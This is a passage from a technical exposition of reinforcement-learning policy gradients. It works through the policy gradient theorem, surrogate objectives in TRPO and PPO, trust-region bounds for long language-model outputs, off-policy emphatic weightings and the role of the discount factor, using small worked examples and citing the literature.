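The middle column assigns the effect to the states where the agent collects the reward, while the last column assigns it to the states where the agent made the choice that led there. A learner can use the last column's version much more easily because it needs only the value of each available action in each state. It doesn't have to work out how every earlier choice changed its chance of being in that state.

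If actions had no influence on the next state, $\nabla P_\pi$ would be zero, and so would the policy's effect on future states. The action value would still include a next-state term, but that term would be the same for every action and would cancel like a baseline.

### Every score against every reward

The same accounting works with single runs and no matrices. The probability of a whole run is a product of the start probability, the action probabilities and the transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities contain the parameters, so the derivative of the log of this product is the sum of the scores. The gradient is therefore the expected product of two sums:

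$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big)\Big(\sum_k \gamma^k r_k\Big)\right]$$

This way of differentiating an expectation, the likelihood-ratio method, is older than reinforcement learning. In *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, Baxter and Bartlett (2001) trace it to work from 1968 and 1969 on independent random samples. Other researchers extended that work to Markov decision processes in the 1980s.

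Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for each pair of steps, the score at step $t$ times the reward at step $k$. In the game at $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected values of the first few terms are:

| | Reward at step 0 | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Reward at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score at step 0** | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score at step 1** | 0 | −0.45 | 0.81 | 0 |
| **Score at step 2** | 0 | 0 | −0.405 | 0.729 |
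| **Score at step 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3645 |

Below the diagonal, the reward came before the action. These terms average to zero in any environment, because the earlier reward is already fixed when the agent acts and so cancels like a baseline. For $k < t$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\,r_k\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[r_k \sum_a \pi(a|s_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(a|s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[r_k \sum_a \nabla\pi(a|s_t)\Big] = 0$$

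In a single run the terms are generally not zero. At $p = 0.5$ the score is 2 or −2, so if the first reward is −1, each later score times that reward is −2 or 2 with equal chance. A run of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs of a reward and a later score, and learners leave these terms out because they add noise.

The diagonal pairs each action with its own immediate reward. Summed over all steps, it is the direct effect, $-0.5/(1-0.9) = -5$.

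The cross-step terms, which pair an action with a later reward, lie above the diagonal. In general they sum to the future-state effect, which in the game is $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$. Only the next step's reward contributes in the game, because the state records only the previous action. If actions had longer-lasting effects, each action's row would have more nonzero entries.

The theorem sums this table by rows. Each row contains all the terms that include one action's score, and its sum is $\gamma^t$ times the expected product of that score and the action value. For example, the first row sums to $\gamma - \tfrac12 = 0.4$.

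Differentiating the state distribution amounts to summing the same table by columns. Each column sum is the derivative of the expected reward at one step. The diagonal term comes from changing the choice at that step, and the cross-step terms come from how earlier choices change the chance of being in each state at that step. The first column sums to −0.5 and the later columns sum to 4.5 in total, which matches the result of differentiating the return directly. This split differs from the one into −5 and 9 because each later column contains part of the direct effect and part of the future-state effect.

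A learner can also work by columns without knowing $\nabla d$. Baxter and Bartlett's algorithm for the average-reward objective keeps a running sum of past scores, multiplies each new reward by that sum, and averages the results. It needs no value function and stores only two numbers per policy parameter. In an endless run, the sum would keep getting noisier, so the algorithm shrinks the old scores by a constant factor at each step. This reduces the noise but makes the estimates biased.

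### The older sensitivity analysis

The matrix identity belongs to research on how the long-run behaviour of a Markov chain responds to small changes in its transition probabilities. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. It can describe a system with no agent or policy, such as a network of queues. Baxter and Bartlett treat this general case and don't specify how the transition probabilities depend on the parameters.

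Their starting point is the long-run distribution, now without discounting, which satisfies $d = dP_\pi$. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla d\,(I - P_\pi) = d\,\nabla P_\pi$$

The next step would be to invert $I - P_\pi$, but without discounting this matrix has no inverse. They get around this by using the fact that the shares of time always sum to 1, so the entries of $\nabla d$ sum to 0. If $e$ is a column of ones, then $\nabla d\, e = 0$, and adding the matrix $ed$ inside the bracket changes nothing on the left. The enlarged matrix does have an inverse:

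$$\nabla d = d\,\nabla P_\pi\,(I - P_\pi + ed)^{-1}$$

Multiplying by the rewards gives $\nabla d\,r_\pi = d\,\nabla P_\pi\, V$, where $V$ now holds the average-reward state values. The inverse produces these values plus a constant, but each row of $\nabla P_\pi$ sums to zero, so the constant cancels. In the game this equals 1, which is the future-state effect from the first calculation with average rewards.

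Baxter and Bartlett point out that evaluating this formula exactly is rarely worthwhile when the agent can observe the full state, because standard methods can find the best policy whenever there are few enough states to do so. The formula is more useful as a quantity to estimate from samples.

The 1997 paper by Cao and Chen, one of the theorem's forerunners, comes from this field, where researchers call the vector $V$ the potentials. More recent work returns to this approach. *Understanding Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2022) derives policy gradients from the sensitivity of state visits and recommends this as a general method that also covers deterministic policies. *Policy Optimization Algorithms in a Unified Framework* (2025) extends a later treatment by Cao to natural policy gradients and to TRPO and PPO, two popular algorithms that limit how far each update moves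 the policy. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) differentiates the discounted frequency of each state-action pair and obtains the policy gradient theorem as a corollary.

Huang and Jiang (2024), in *Occupancy-based Policy Gradient*, build a learning algorithm that computes the gradient from the derivative of the state visitation distribution, without modelling values. This is useful for goals other than expected reward, such as visiting all states as evenly as possible. Such a goal depends on the whole distribution, so it can't be written as a sum of fixed per-state rewards.

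### What "does not appear" means

In the original paper, Sutton and colleagues write that "the effect of policy changes on the distribution of states does not appear". This correctly describes the formula, which has no terms containing $\nabla d$, but it is easy to misread as a claim that the gradient leaves the effect out or that the theorem assumes there is none. In the game, leaving the effect out would give −5 instead of 4, and the agent would learn to defect. Lehmann says more carefully that the theorem gives a form of the gradient that does not involve the derivative of the state distribution.

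*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) says that the theorem does not treat visitation $d$ and values $Q$ as explicit functions of the policy parameters. This is fine as a recipe for computing the gradient, since one evaluates $d$ and $Q$ at the current parameters, holds them fixed, and differentiates only $\pi$. But it misdescribes $d$ and $Q$, which both change with the policy.

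The recipe also gives the full gradient only when applied to the right expression. Holding $d$ fixed in $\sum_s d(s)\sum_a\pi(a|s)R(s,a)$, which equals performance, gives only the direct effect. The full gradient comes from holding $d$ and $Q$ fixed in $\sum_s d(s)\sum_a\pi(a|s)Q(s,a)$, which does not equal performance. With the start state and $p = 0.5$ used above, performance is −2, but the expression with $Q$ is −24.5 because it counts a late reward again in the value of every earlier state. Its derivative with $d$ and $Q$ held fixed is still 4, the full gradient.

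Rawat also writes, loosely, that the gradients of the transition probabilities never appear, and Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, conflates this with the absence of $\nabla d$. The statement is true of $P(s'|s,a)$, the environment's response to a given action, which doesn't depend on the policy parameters, but not of $P_\pi(s'|s)$, the chance of moving between two states under the policy. The derivative of $P_\pi$ appears in the theorem as $\nabla\pi$ times $P$, and without it there would be no effect on future states.

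Some algorithms really do lose part of the effect, though. The remark by Morimura and colleagues that most methods neglect $\nabla d$, or make no explicit use of it, concerns the average-reward objective. The theorem for that objective requires undiscounted values, and many algorithms use discounted ones. Baxter and Bartlett worked out what this costs. Let $d$ be the long-run shares of time and $V_\gamma$ the discounted state values. Then the future-state effect is

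$$\nabla d\,r_\pi = \gamma\,d\,\nabla P_\pi\,V_\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\nabla d\,V_\gamma$$

An algorithm that uses discounted values in the theorem includes the first term but omits the second. In the game at $\gamma = 0.9$, the first term is 0.9 and the second is 0.1, so the algorithm computes −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4, while the true gradient is 0.5. Here the error changes only the size of the update, but in other environments it can change the direction.

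Baxter and Bartlett proved that the missing term vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Their bound on the error, for chains whose transition matrix has distinct eigenvalues, contains the factor

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma|\lambda_2|}$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value. Its size is close to 1 when the chain takes a long time to forget where it started. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is about 0.02 for $|\lambda_2| = 0.5$ but about 0.5 for $|\lambda_2| = 0.99$. So a discount factor that is harmless in a fast-moving environment can hide much of the future-state effect in a slow one. Wu and colleagues give an error of the same form for popular implementations that do not follow an exact policy gradient, and they see its small size near $\gamma = 1$ as one reason why those implementations work anyway.

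## What happens when the visited states come from another policy?

The policy gradient theorem gives the gradient of performance at one policy, and the states in the formula must come from that same policy. But practical algorithms take finite steps, so the policy after a step is no longer the one that gathered the data. Many also learn from data that an older or quite different policy gathered. In both cases, the data weight states by how often a policy other than the current one visits them.

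A two-step example shows the consequences. In the first state, the agent chooses "up" or "down". Down ends the episode with no reward, while up leads to a second state, where up earns a reward of 1 and down earns nothing. Without discounting, an agent that chooses up with probability $p$ in both states has a performance of $p^2$.

### The performance difference lemma

Papini's proof of the theorem began from an identity that compares two policies, however far apart they are. Kakade and Langford published it in 2002, and researchers now call it the performance difference lemma:

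$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \sum_s d_{\text{new}}(s) \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

To prove it, run the new policy and add up the old policy's advantages along the way. The expected advantage at step $t$ equals the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1}) - V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$. In the discounted sum, the $V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1})$ from each step cancels against the same value, with a minus sign, from the next step. Only the rewards and the first state value survive:

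$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - V_{\text{old}}(s_0)$$

The right side is the difference in performance. Grouping the left side by state gives the weights $d_{\text{new}}$. The lecture notes *Policy Gradient Theorem* derive the same result by working backwards from the last step, and their version also covers policies that change over time.

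In the example, let $p$ rise from 0.5 to 0.6. Under the old policy, the first state has value 0.25 and the second 0.5. For each state, the table gives the advantage under the old policy, averaged over the new policy's actions, and the expected number of visits per episode.

| State | Average advantage | Visits, old policy | Visits, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| **Second** | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

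With the new visits, the lemma gives an improvement of $0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.11$, so performance rises from 0.25 to 0.36, which is $0.6^2$.

### Keeping the old policy's states

The lemma is hard to use for choosing a new policy, because $d_{\text{new}}$ is unknown until the agent has tried that policy. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, replace it with the old weights, for which the agent already has data. The result is a surrogate objective, a stand-in for performance that an algorithm can maximise:

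$$L(\pi_{\text{new}}) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_s d_{\text{old}}(s) \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

The surrogate equals true performance at the old policy, because the average advantages are zero there. It also has the same gradient there, because differentiating $\pi_{\text{new}}$ with the old weights and advantages held fixed gives the policy gradient theorem.

Away from the old policy, subtracting the surrogate from the lemma leaves an error of

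$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - L(\pi_{\text{new}}) = \sum_s \big[d_{\text{new}}(s) - d_{\text{old}}(s)\big] \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

Both factors are zero at the old policy and grow roughly in proportion to the step, so their product grows roughly with the square of the step. Halving a small step cuts the error to about a quarter. In the example, the surrogate is $0.25 + 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.35$, and the true value is 0.36. The 0.01 difference is the 0.1 extra visits to the second state times the 0.1 improvement in the agent's choices there.

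This kind of error can also make the surrogate rise when true performance falls. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of choosing up in the first and second states, both initially 0.5. Suppose $p_1$ rises to 1 and $p_2$ falls to 0.1. The surrogate rises to 0.30 because it weights the worse choices in the second state by the old policy's probability of visiting it, 0.5. But the new policy always reaches that state, so its true performance is only 0.10.

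In the game against one's own past, the surrogate is exact for a step of any size. Raising the probability of cooperation brings the same average advantage in both states, so it doesn't matter which state the agent visits more often.

### How large a step is safe?

Schulman and colleagues bound the damage that the outdated weights can do. Their measure of the step is the total variation distance between the old and new action probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. With two actions it is simply the change in the probability of either one. Let $\alpha$ be the largest such distance in any state, and $\epsilon$ the largest absolute advantage. Then

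$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

Kakade and Langford proved a similar bound for updates in which the new policy is a mixture of the old policy and another one. Schulman and colleagues extended it to any pair of stochastic policies.

The penalty contains the square of $1-\gamma$ because a longer horizon gives more steps at which an error can occur and more time for the old and new policies to reach different states. One of their proofs pairs a run of each policy so that, whenever both runs are in the same state, they take the same action with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The chance that the runs have separated by step $t$ is then at most $\alpha t$. The average advantage of the new policy's actions is at most $2\alpha\epsilon$ in any state, so using the wrong state distribution at step $t$ adds an error of at most $2 \times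 \alpha t \times 2\alpha\epsilon = 4\alpha^2\epsilon t$. Discounting these errors and summing them over all steps gives the penalty, because $\sum_t \gamma^t t = \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$.

If an algorithm maximises the surrogate minus this penalty at every update, and the advantages are exact, performance never falls. However, the steps would be tiny, because the surrogate gain is at most $2\alpha\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds the penalty only if $\alpha < (1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound can't guarantee improvement for any update that changes the action probabilities in some state by a distance of more than about 0.005.

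Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead maximises the surrogate within a trust region, a set of policies close to the old one. Closeness is measured by the KL divergence, another measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. Limiting it in every state would impose too many constraints, so TRPO limits its average over the states that the old policy visits. They call this a heuristic, and their theorem no longer covers it. In their experiments on simulated walking, hopping and swimming and on Atari games, performance still tended to improve from one update to the next.

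*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later supplied some of the missing theory by deriving worst-case bounds from the average divergence that TRPO limits. These bounds cap how much performance an update can lose, but they don't guarantee that it will improve performance.

### How PPO relies on small steps

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, came out in 2017 as a simpler alternative to TRPO. It gathers a batch of data and then makes several updates from it. For each sampled action it computes the ratio $\rho = \pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)$ and maximises the average of

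$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the estimated advantage and "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. A typical $c$ is 0.2. The ratio corrects for the new policy choosing actions at different rates, but nothing in the formula corrects for its reaching different states. PPO relies on the policy staying close enough for that not to matter.

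Clipping is meant to keep the new policy close to the one that collected the data. If an action has a positive advantage and its probability ratio is already above 1.2, the objective is flat, so that sample doesn't raise the action's probability further. This is a weaker control than a direct limit on the policy step, because updates from other samples can still push the ratio out of range.

The ratio for one sampled action is also a poor measure of how far the policy has moved. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows this for language models, which choose each token (a word or piece of a word) from a very large vocabulary. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 0.01 of the probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.808,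 which is within the usual clipping range, although 0.19 of the probability has moved to other tokens. The total variation distance is half the average of $|\rho - 1|$ over the old policy's actions, so PPO in effect estimates it from a single sample.

### Long outputs and stale samples

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. A change in an early token changes every later state. The model usually receives a single reward $R$ at the end, with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), which makes the bound with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ infinite. Qi and colleagues derive a version of the bound for responses of up to $T$ tokens.

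The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so changing the policy multiplies it by $\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_T$. The exact change in performance is the old policy's average of $R\,(\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_T - 1)$. The surrogate replaces the term in parentheses with the sum of the separate changes, $(\rho_1 - 1) + \dots + (\rho_T - 1)$, which leaves out every product of two or more changes. In the two-step example, only "up, up" earns a reward, its old probability is 0.25, and both ratios are 1.2. The exact gain is $0.25 \times (1.44 - 1) = 0.11$, while the surrogate gives $0.25 \times (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.10$.

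Products matter far more in long responses. If each of 4,096 tokens in a response becomes 0.1% more likely, the response as a whole becomes about 60 times as likely. The surrogate treats it as about 5.1 times as likely. (Ratios usually fall on both sides of 1, so real responses tend to change less than this.)

Qi and colleagues bound the error by $2\xi T(T-1)\alpha^2$, where $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward. In the two-step example, this bound is 0.04, four times the actual error. The factor $T(T-1)$ is twice the number of pairs of an earlier and a later token, so the bound grows with the square of the length. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for 4,096 tokens and a reward of at most 1, the classical bound on the error is 1,677 even if the KL divergence never exceeds 0.0001 at any token.

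They also derive tighter bounds, some of which grow only in proportion to $T$. With further assumptions about how little the policies differ over a whole response, the best of these comes to 8.2, or 4.1 if the total variation distances are also known and small. That is a big improvement, but still several times the largest possible reward. The usual argument for small steps therefore gives no useful guarantee at this length and divergence, although the surrogate may not be badly wrong in practice, because these are worst-case bounds.

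Qi and colleagues give another bound, which replaces the penalty with $4\xi\bar D$, where $\bar D$ is the total variation distance summed over a response and averaged over responses. This penalty is much smaller for long responses, but the surrogate's gain can't exceed $2\xi\bar D$, because $\bar D$ is half the average sum of $|\rho_t - 1|$. The penalty is therefore at least twice the gain, so the bound can limit how much performance drops but can't guarantee that it improves.

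The old and new policies can differ even before the first update. Li and colleagues list three causes:

- Developers generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and small numerical differences between the two change the token probabilities.
- Some models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and a tiny numerical difference can switch which ones.
- In large systems the machines that generate text may still be running an older version of the model.

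The two papers propose different remedies. Qi and colleagues replace PPO's ratio test with an estimate of the divergence. They report more stable and efficient training on competition mathematics than with GRPO, a common variant of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt instead of training a critic. Li and colleagues argue that screening individual tokens isn't enough, because it leaves the two policies as far apart as before. Their method discards the whole response if the divergence at any of its tokens is too large. The method can check only the texts that the model generated, though, while their bounds depend on the largest divergence after any possible text.

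This work still starts from the 2015 theory. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (October 2026) uses the same bound to motivate its treatment of language-model algorithms.

### Learning from another policy's data

In off-policy learning, the agent uses data gathered by a behaviour policy $\mu$ to improve a different target policy $\pi$, without assuming that the two are close. The agent can therefore reuse old experience, learn from human demonstrations, or explore with one policy while improving another.

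Degris, White and Sutton (2012), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, presented the first algorithm of this kind with both a learned policy and a critic, and called it Off-PAC. Their objective is the target policy's value, averaged over the states that the behaviour policy visits:

$$J_\mu(\theta) = \sum_s d_\mu(s)\,V(s)$$

Later authors call this the excursion objective, since it scores the target policy as if the agent left its usual behaviour at some point and followed the target policy from there. The weights $d_\mu$ do not depend on $\theta$, so differentiating the objective never produces a $\nabla d$. It does produce a derivative of the action values:

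$$\nabla J_\mu = \sum_s d_\mu(s) \sum_a \Big[\nabla\pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a) + \pi(a|s)\,\nabla Q(s,a)\Big]$$

Degris and colleagues drop the term containing $\nabla Q$ because it is hard to estimate step by step from another policy's data. Later papers call what remains a semi-gradient.

In the two-step example, suppose the old data contain $b$ visits to the second state for each visit to the first. The objective is then $p_1p_2 + bp_2$. Its true derivative with respect to $p_2$ is $b + p_1$, but the semi-gradient gives only $b$. If the target policy has $p_1 = 0.9$ and the behaviour policy chose up in the first state one time in ten, then $b = 0.1$, so the true derivative is 1.0 and the semi-gradient is 0.1.

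The semi-gradient accounts for the policy's effect on future states. Its derivative with respect to $p_1$ is $p_2$, which is correct and consists entirely of credit for reaching the second state. However, it weights the states incorrectly. The target policy would reach the second state in nine out of ten episodes, but the update gives that state the weight it had under the behaviour policy.

In this example the mistake only slows learning, because both derivatives still have the right sign. Degris and colleagues proved more generally that, if the policy has separate parameters for each state, the semi-gradient is zero at the same policies as the true gradient. They originally made a stronger claim about policies whose parameters affect several states, but corrected it after finding an error in the proof. They also expected the approximation to work when the discount factor is small, since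 later choices then matter little.

### Restoring the missing weight

Imani, Graves and White (2018), in *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings*, recover the true gradient by changing only the weights on the states. Let $i(s)$ be the interest in a state, a number that says how much the objective cares about starting there, so that each state has weight $d_\mu(s)\,i(s)$ in the objective. Define the emphatic weighting $m$ by

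$$m(s') = d_\mu(s')\,i(s') + \gamma \sum_s m(s)\,P_\pi(s'|s)$$

A state's weight is its own weight in the objective plus the weight that flows into it when the agent follows the target policy from other states. The gradient is then

$$\nabla J_\mu = \sum_s m(s) \sum_a \nabla\pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a)$$

The proof is the on-policy proof with different starting weights. The equation for $\nabla V$ holds in every state, whichever policy gathered the data. Expanding it from the weights $d_\mu(s)\,i(s)$ instead of from $s_0$ produces $m$ instead of $d$. In the example, with an interest of 1 everywhere, the second state gets the correct weight, $b + p_1$.

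An agent can estimate $m$ from the behaviour policy's data with a running total:

$$F_t = i(s_t) + \gamma\,\frac{\pi(a_{t-1}|s_{t-1})}{\mu(a_{t-1}|s_{t-1})}\,F_{t-1}$$

The total restarts with each episode. In the example, it is 1 in the first state. If the agent then chooses up, the ratio is $0.9/0.1 = 9$, so the total in the second state is $1 + 9 = 10$. That state appears in one episode out of ten, so its average weight per episode is 1.0. Multiplying each update by $F_t$ therefore gives the correct gradient on average, if the critic is accurate.

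The algorithm in Maei's *Convergent Actor-Critic Algorithms Under Off-Policy Training and Function Approximation*, which came out earlier in 2018, also keeps a running total of this form, a decaying sum of past scores. Its expected policy update is the exact gradient of its objective.

Even with the corrected gradient, the excursion objective may not be the right one. An agent that will start every episode in the first state should maximize $p_1p_2$, whose derivative with respect to $p_2$ is 0.9 here, not 1.0. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (Graves, Imani and colleagues, 2021) makes this point and shows that the same method works for both objectives. Setting the interest in each state $s$ to the probability of starting there divided by $d_\mu(s)$ turns the objective into ordinary start-state performance. In the example, the second state's own interest is then zero, the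 running total there is 9, and the average weight is 0.9.

Old data can still be an advantage. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both 0, the on-policy gradient of $p_1p_2$ is zero and the agent never learns. *Policy gradients* explains that, in general, a policy gets no updates in states it cannot reach, so gradient ascent can stall at a poor policy. With the excursion objective, the derivative with respect to $p_2$ is $b$, so learning starts if the old data includes any visits to the second state.

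### When the wrong weights lead to the wrong policy

Imani and colleagues built a small environment in which the semi-gradient leads the agent to a worse policy, rather than just slowing its learning. An episode starts in state S0, where action A0 leads to S1 and action A1 leads to S2. The policy can't distinguish S1 from S2, so it must use the same action probabilities in both. The best action is A0 in S1 and A1 in S2. Choosing A0 in both is the better compromise because its reward in S1 is larger than the reward for A1 in S2, though less than three times as large.

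The behaviour policy takes A0 a quarter of the time, so S2 appears three times as often as S1 in the data. The weights are 0.5 for S0, 0.125 for S1 and 0.375 for S2. The target policy starts close to the best one, taking A0 with probability 0.9 in every state, so it would mostly reach S1 from S0. Without discounting, the emphatic weights are $0.125 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.575$ for S1 and $0.375 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.425$ for S2, so S1 now has more weight than S2.

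With the behaviour policy's weights, S2 outweighs S1, so the agent shifts towards A1 in both states. This makes S1 less valuable, so the agent also learns to avoid S1 when it is in S0. It ends up taking A1 everywhere, which scores lower than its starting policy. With emphatic weights, the agent improves until it reaches the best available policy. Imani and colleagues gave both methods exact action values, so critic errors can't explain the difference. Graves and colleagues later proved, for a version with a bonus for randomness, that semi-gradient updates move the agent away from the best policy even if it starts there.

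Estimating the weights is harder than the small example suggests. The ratios multiply along an episode, so a few samples can dominate the total, which also contains ratios from earlier versions of the changing target policy. When Imani and colleagues added long chains of states before S1 and S2, the estimated weights gave clearly worse results than the exact ones, though still better than the semi-gradient. On a version with continuous actions, the method with estimated weights did not outperform deterministic policy gradient, a popular algorithm that also uses the semi-gradient. They also found that an equal blend of $F_t$ and the plain interest was enough to reach the best policy in the three-state environment.

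Other researchers correct the weights directly by multiplying each sample by a density ratio, the target policy's weight on a state divided by the behaviour policy's. Liu and colleagues (2020) did this for start-state performance, and Kallus and Uehara (2020) for episodes of fixed length. In the two-step example, the ratio for the second state is $0.9/0.1 = 9$. A density ratio depends only on the current state, so the agent doesn't have to multiply many noisy factors in a long episode. But the agent has to learn the ratio, and Graves and colleagues warn that the estimates can be extremely biased, both by how they are initialised and by the functions available to represent them. Reweighting also can't help with states that are missing from the data.

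Graves and colleagues attribute the success of semi-gradient algorithms, despite the counterexample, partly to the size of the policy's function class. If one setting of the parameters can make the best choice in every state, the weights don't need to balance one state against another, and both gradients lead to the same solution. Their later version learns the emphatic weights directly instead of multiplying ratios. It performed at least as well as Off-PAC in two classic control tasks and one image-based environment.

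## What does a discount factor of zero remove?

With $\gamma = 0$, the action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward $R(s,a)$. The value of the next state is multiplied by $\gamma$ in $Q$, so it drops out, along with the action's effect on future states. In the table that pairs every score with every reward, only the terms that pair a score with a reward from the same step remain. But "policy gradient with a discount factor of zero" can mean two different procedures, and only one of them computes the gradient of its stated objective.

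### The theorem at zero and the usual update

Taken literally, the theorem also discounts the states. At $\gamma = 0$ the visitation weight $\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$ is 1 for the start state and 0 for every other state, which leaves

$$\nabla J = \sum_a \nabla\pi(a|s_0)\,R(s_0,a)$$

With a discount factor of zero, the policy gradient theorem gives the exact gradient of the expected reward for the first action. Nothing is missing from this gradient, because later rewards don't count towards performance.

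Practical learners don't work this way, since they would learn nothing about how to act after the first step. *Classical Policy Gradient* connects the problem to Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, under which an optimal policy must continue to act optimally from whatever state its first decisions lead to. The start-state objective prioritizes the first state. When the same parameters determine actions in many states, this can conflict with acting well later, especially if $\gamma$ is small and runs start in only a few states.

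The usual myopic update instead applies the same rule at every state the agent visits:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\,r_t$$

Over a long run, the update's average direction is $\sum_s d(s)\sum_a \nabla\pi(a|s)R(s,a)$, where $d(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$. This is the direct effect of changing the action probabilities on average reward. The update treats $d$ as fixed, even though it depends on the policy.

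In the two-step example from the discussion of off-policy learning, the agent earns 1 if it chooses up in both states and nothing otherwise, so its performance is $p_1p_2$.

| | Derivative for $p_1$ | Derivative for $p_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Theorem at $\gamma = 0$** | 0 | 0 |
| **Myopic update at every state** | 0 | $p_1$ |
| **True undiscounted gradient** | $p_2$ | $p_1$ |

If both probabilities start at 0.5, the theorem's update at $\gamma = 0$ changes neither of them, because the first action never earns an immediate reward. The myopic update raises $p_2$ towards 1 but leaves $p_1$ at 0.5, so performance never exceeds 0.5. No function of $p_1$ and $p_2$ has the derivatives in the middle row. Nota and Thomas (2020) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that, for any $\gamma < 1$, an update without the discounted state weights is in general not the gradient of any function.

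### Deriving the missing term

For the average-reward objective, we have already seen that an algorithm with discounted values omits the term $(1-\gamma)\,\nabla d\,V_\gamma$. To see where this term comes from, take the equation for the discounted state values, $V_\gamma = r_\pi + \gamma P_\pi V_\gamma$, and multiply both sides by the long-run shares $d$. Since $dP_\pi = d$,

$$J = d\,r_\pi = (1-\gamma)\,d\,V_\gamma$$

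Average reward is therefore the average discounted value of the states the agent visits, times $1-\gamma$. The product rule then gives

$$\nabla J = (1-\gamma)\,d\,\nabla V_\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\nabla d\,V_\gamma$$

We met the first of these terms when looking at updates that leave out the factor $\gamma^t$. It equals the long-run average of $\sum_a \nabla\pi(a|s)Q_\gamma(s,a)$, where $Q_\gamma$ is the discounted action value. Hence

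$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\sum_s d(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a|s)\,Q_\gamma(s,a)}_{\text{discounted update}} \;+\; \underbrace{(1-\gamma)\sum_s \nabla d(s)\,V_\gamma(s)}_{\text{remainder}}$$

Baxter and Bartlett prove this for rewards that depend only on the state. The version here also allows rewards to depend on the action, which adds the direct effect to the discounted update.

At $\gamma = 0$, the state values are the expected immediate rewards. The identity becomes the original split into a direct effect and a future-state effect, and the remainder is the entire future-state effect. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the remainder approaches zero, because $(1-\gamma)V_\gamma(s)$ approaches $J$ in every state and the entries of $\nabla d$ sum to zero.

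In the game against one's own past, the two parts are $\gamma - \tfrac12$ and $1-\gamma$:

| $\gamma$ | Discounted update | Remainder | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **0.25** | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| **0.5** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **0.9** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The update changes sign at $\gamma = \tfrac12$. The agent learns to cooperate when $\gamma$ is above this value, though more slowly than it would with the true gradient, and learns to defect when $\gamma$ is below it. At $\gamma = 0$, the probability of cooperating falls towards 0 and the average reward falls towards −1/2, although an agent that always cooperated would average 0.

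The identity also shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't by itself make an objective short-sighted. Because $J = (1-\gamma)\,d\,V_\gamma$ holds at every discount factor, a learner would find the same best policy at $\gamma = 0$ as at $\gamma = 0.99$ if it maximised the average discounted value of the states it visits and counted its influence on those states. Baxter and Bartlett make a related point about an algorithm that Kimura and colleagues published in 1997. The algorithm estimates $(1-\gamma)\,d\,\nabla V_\gamma$, which differs from the gradient of the expected discounted reward because the long-run distribution $d$ also depends on the parameters.

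*Classical Policy Gradient* reaches the same conclusion for episodes with a fixed maximum length $h$. Its objective is the discounted value of a state, averaged over the states in the episode. At $\gamma = 0$ this is the ordinary undiscounted return divided by $h$, and its gradient has two parts:

$$\frac1h\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big] \;+\; \frac1h\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\sum_{i<t}\nabla\log\pi(a_i|s_i)\Big]$$

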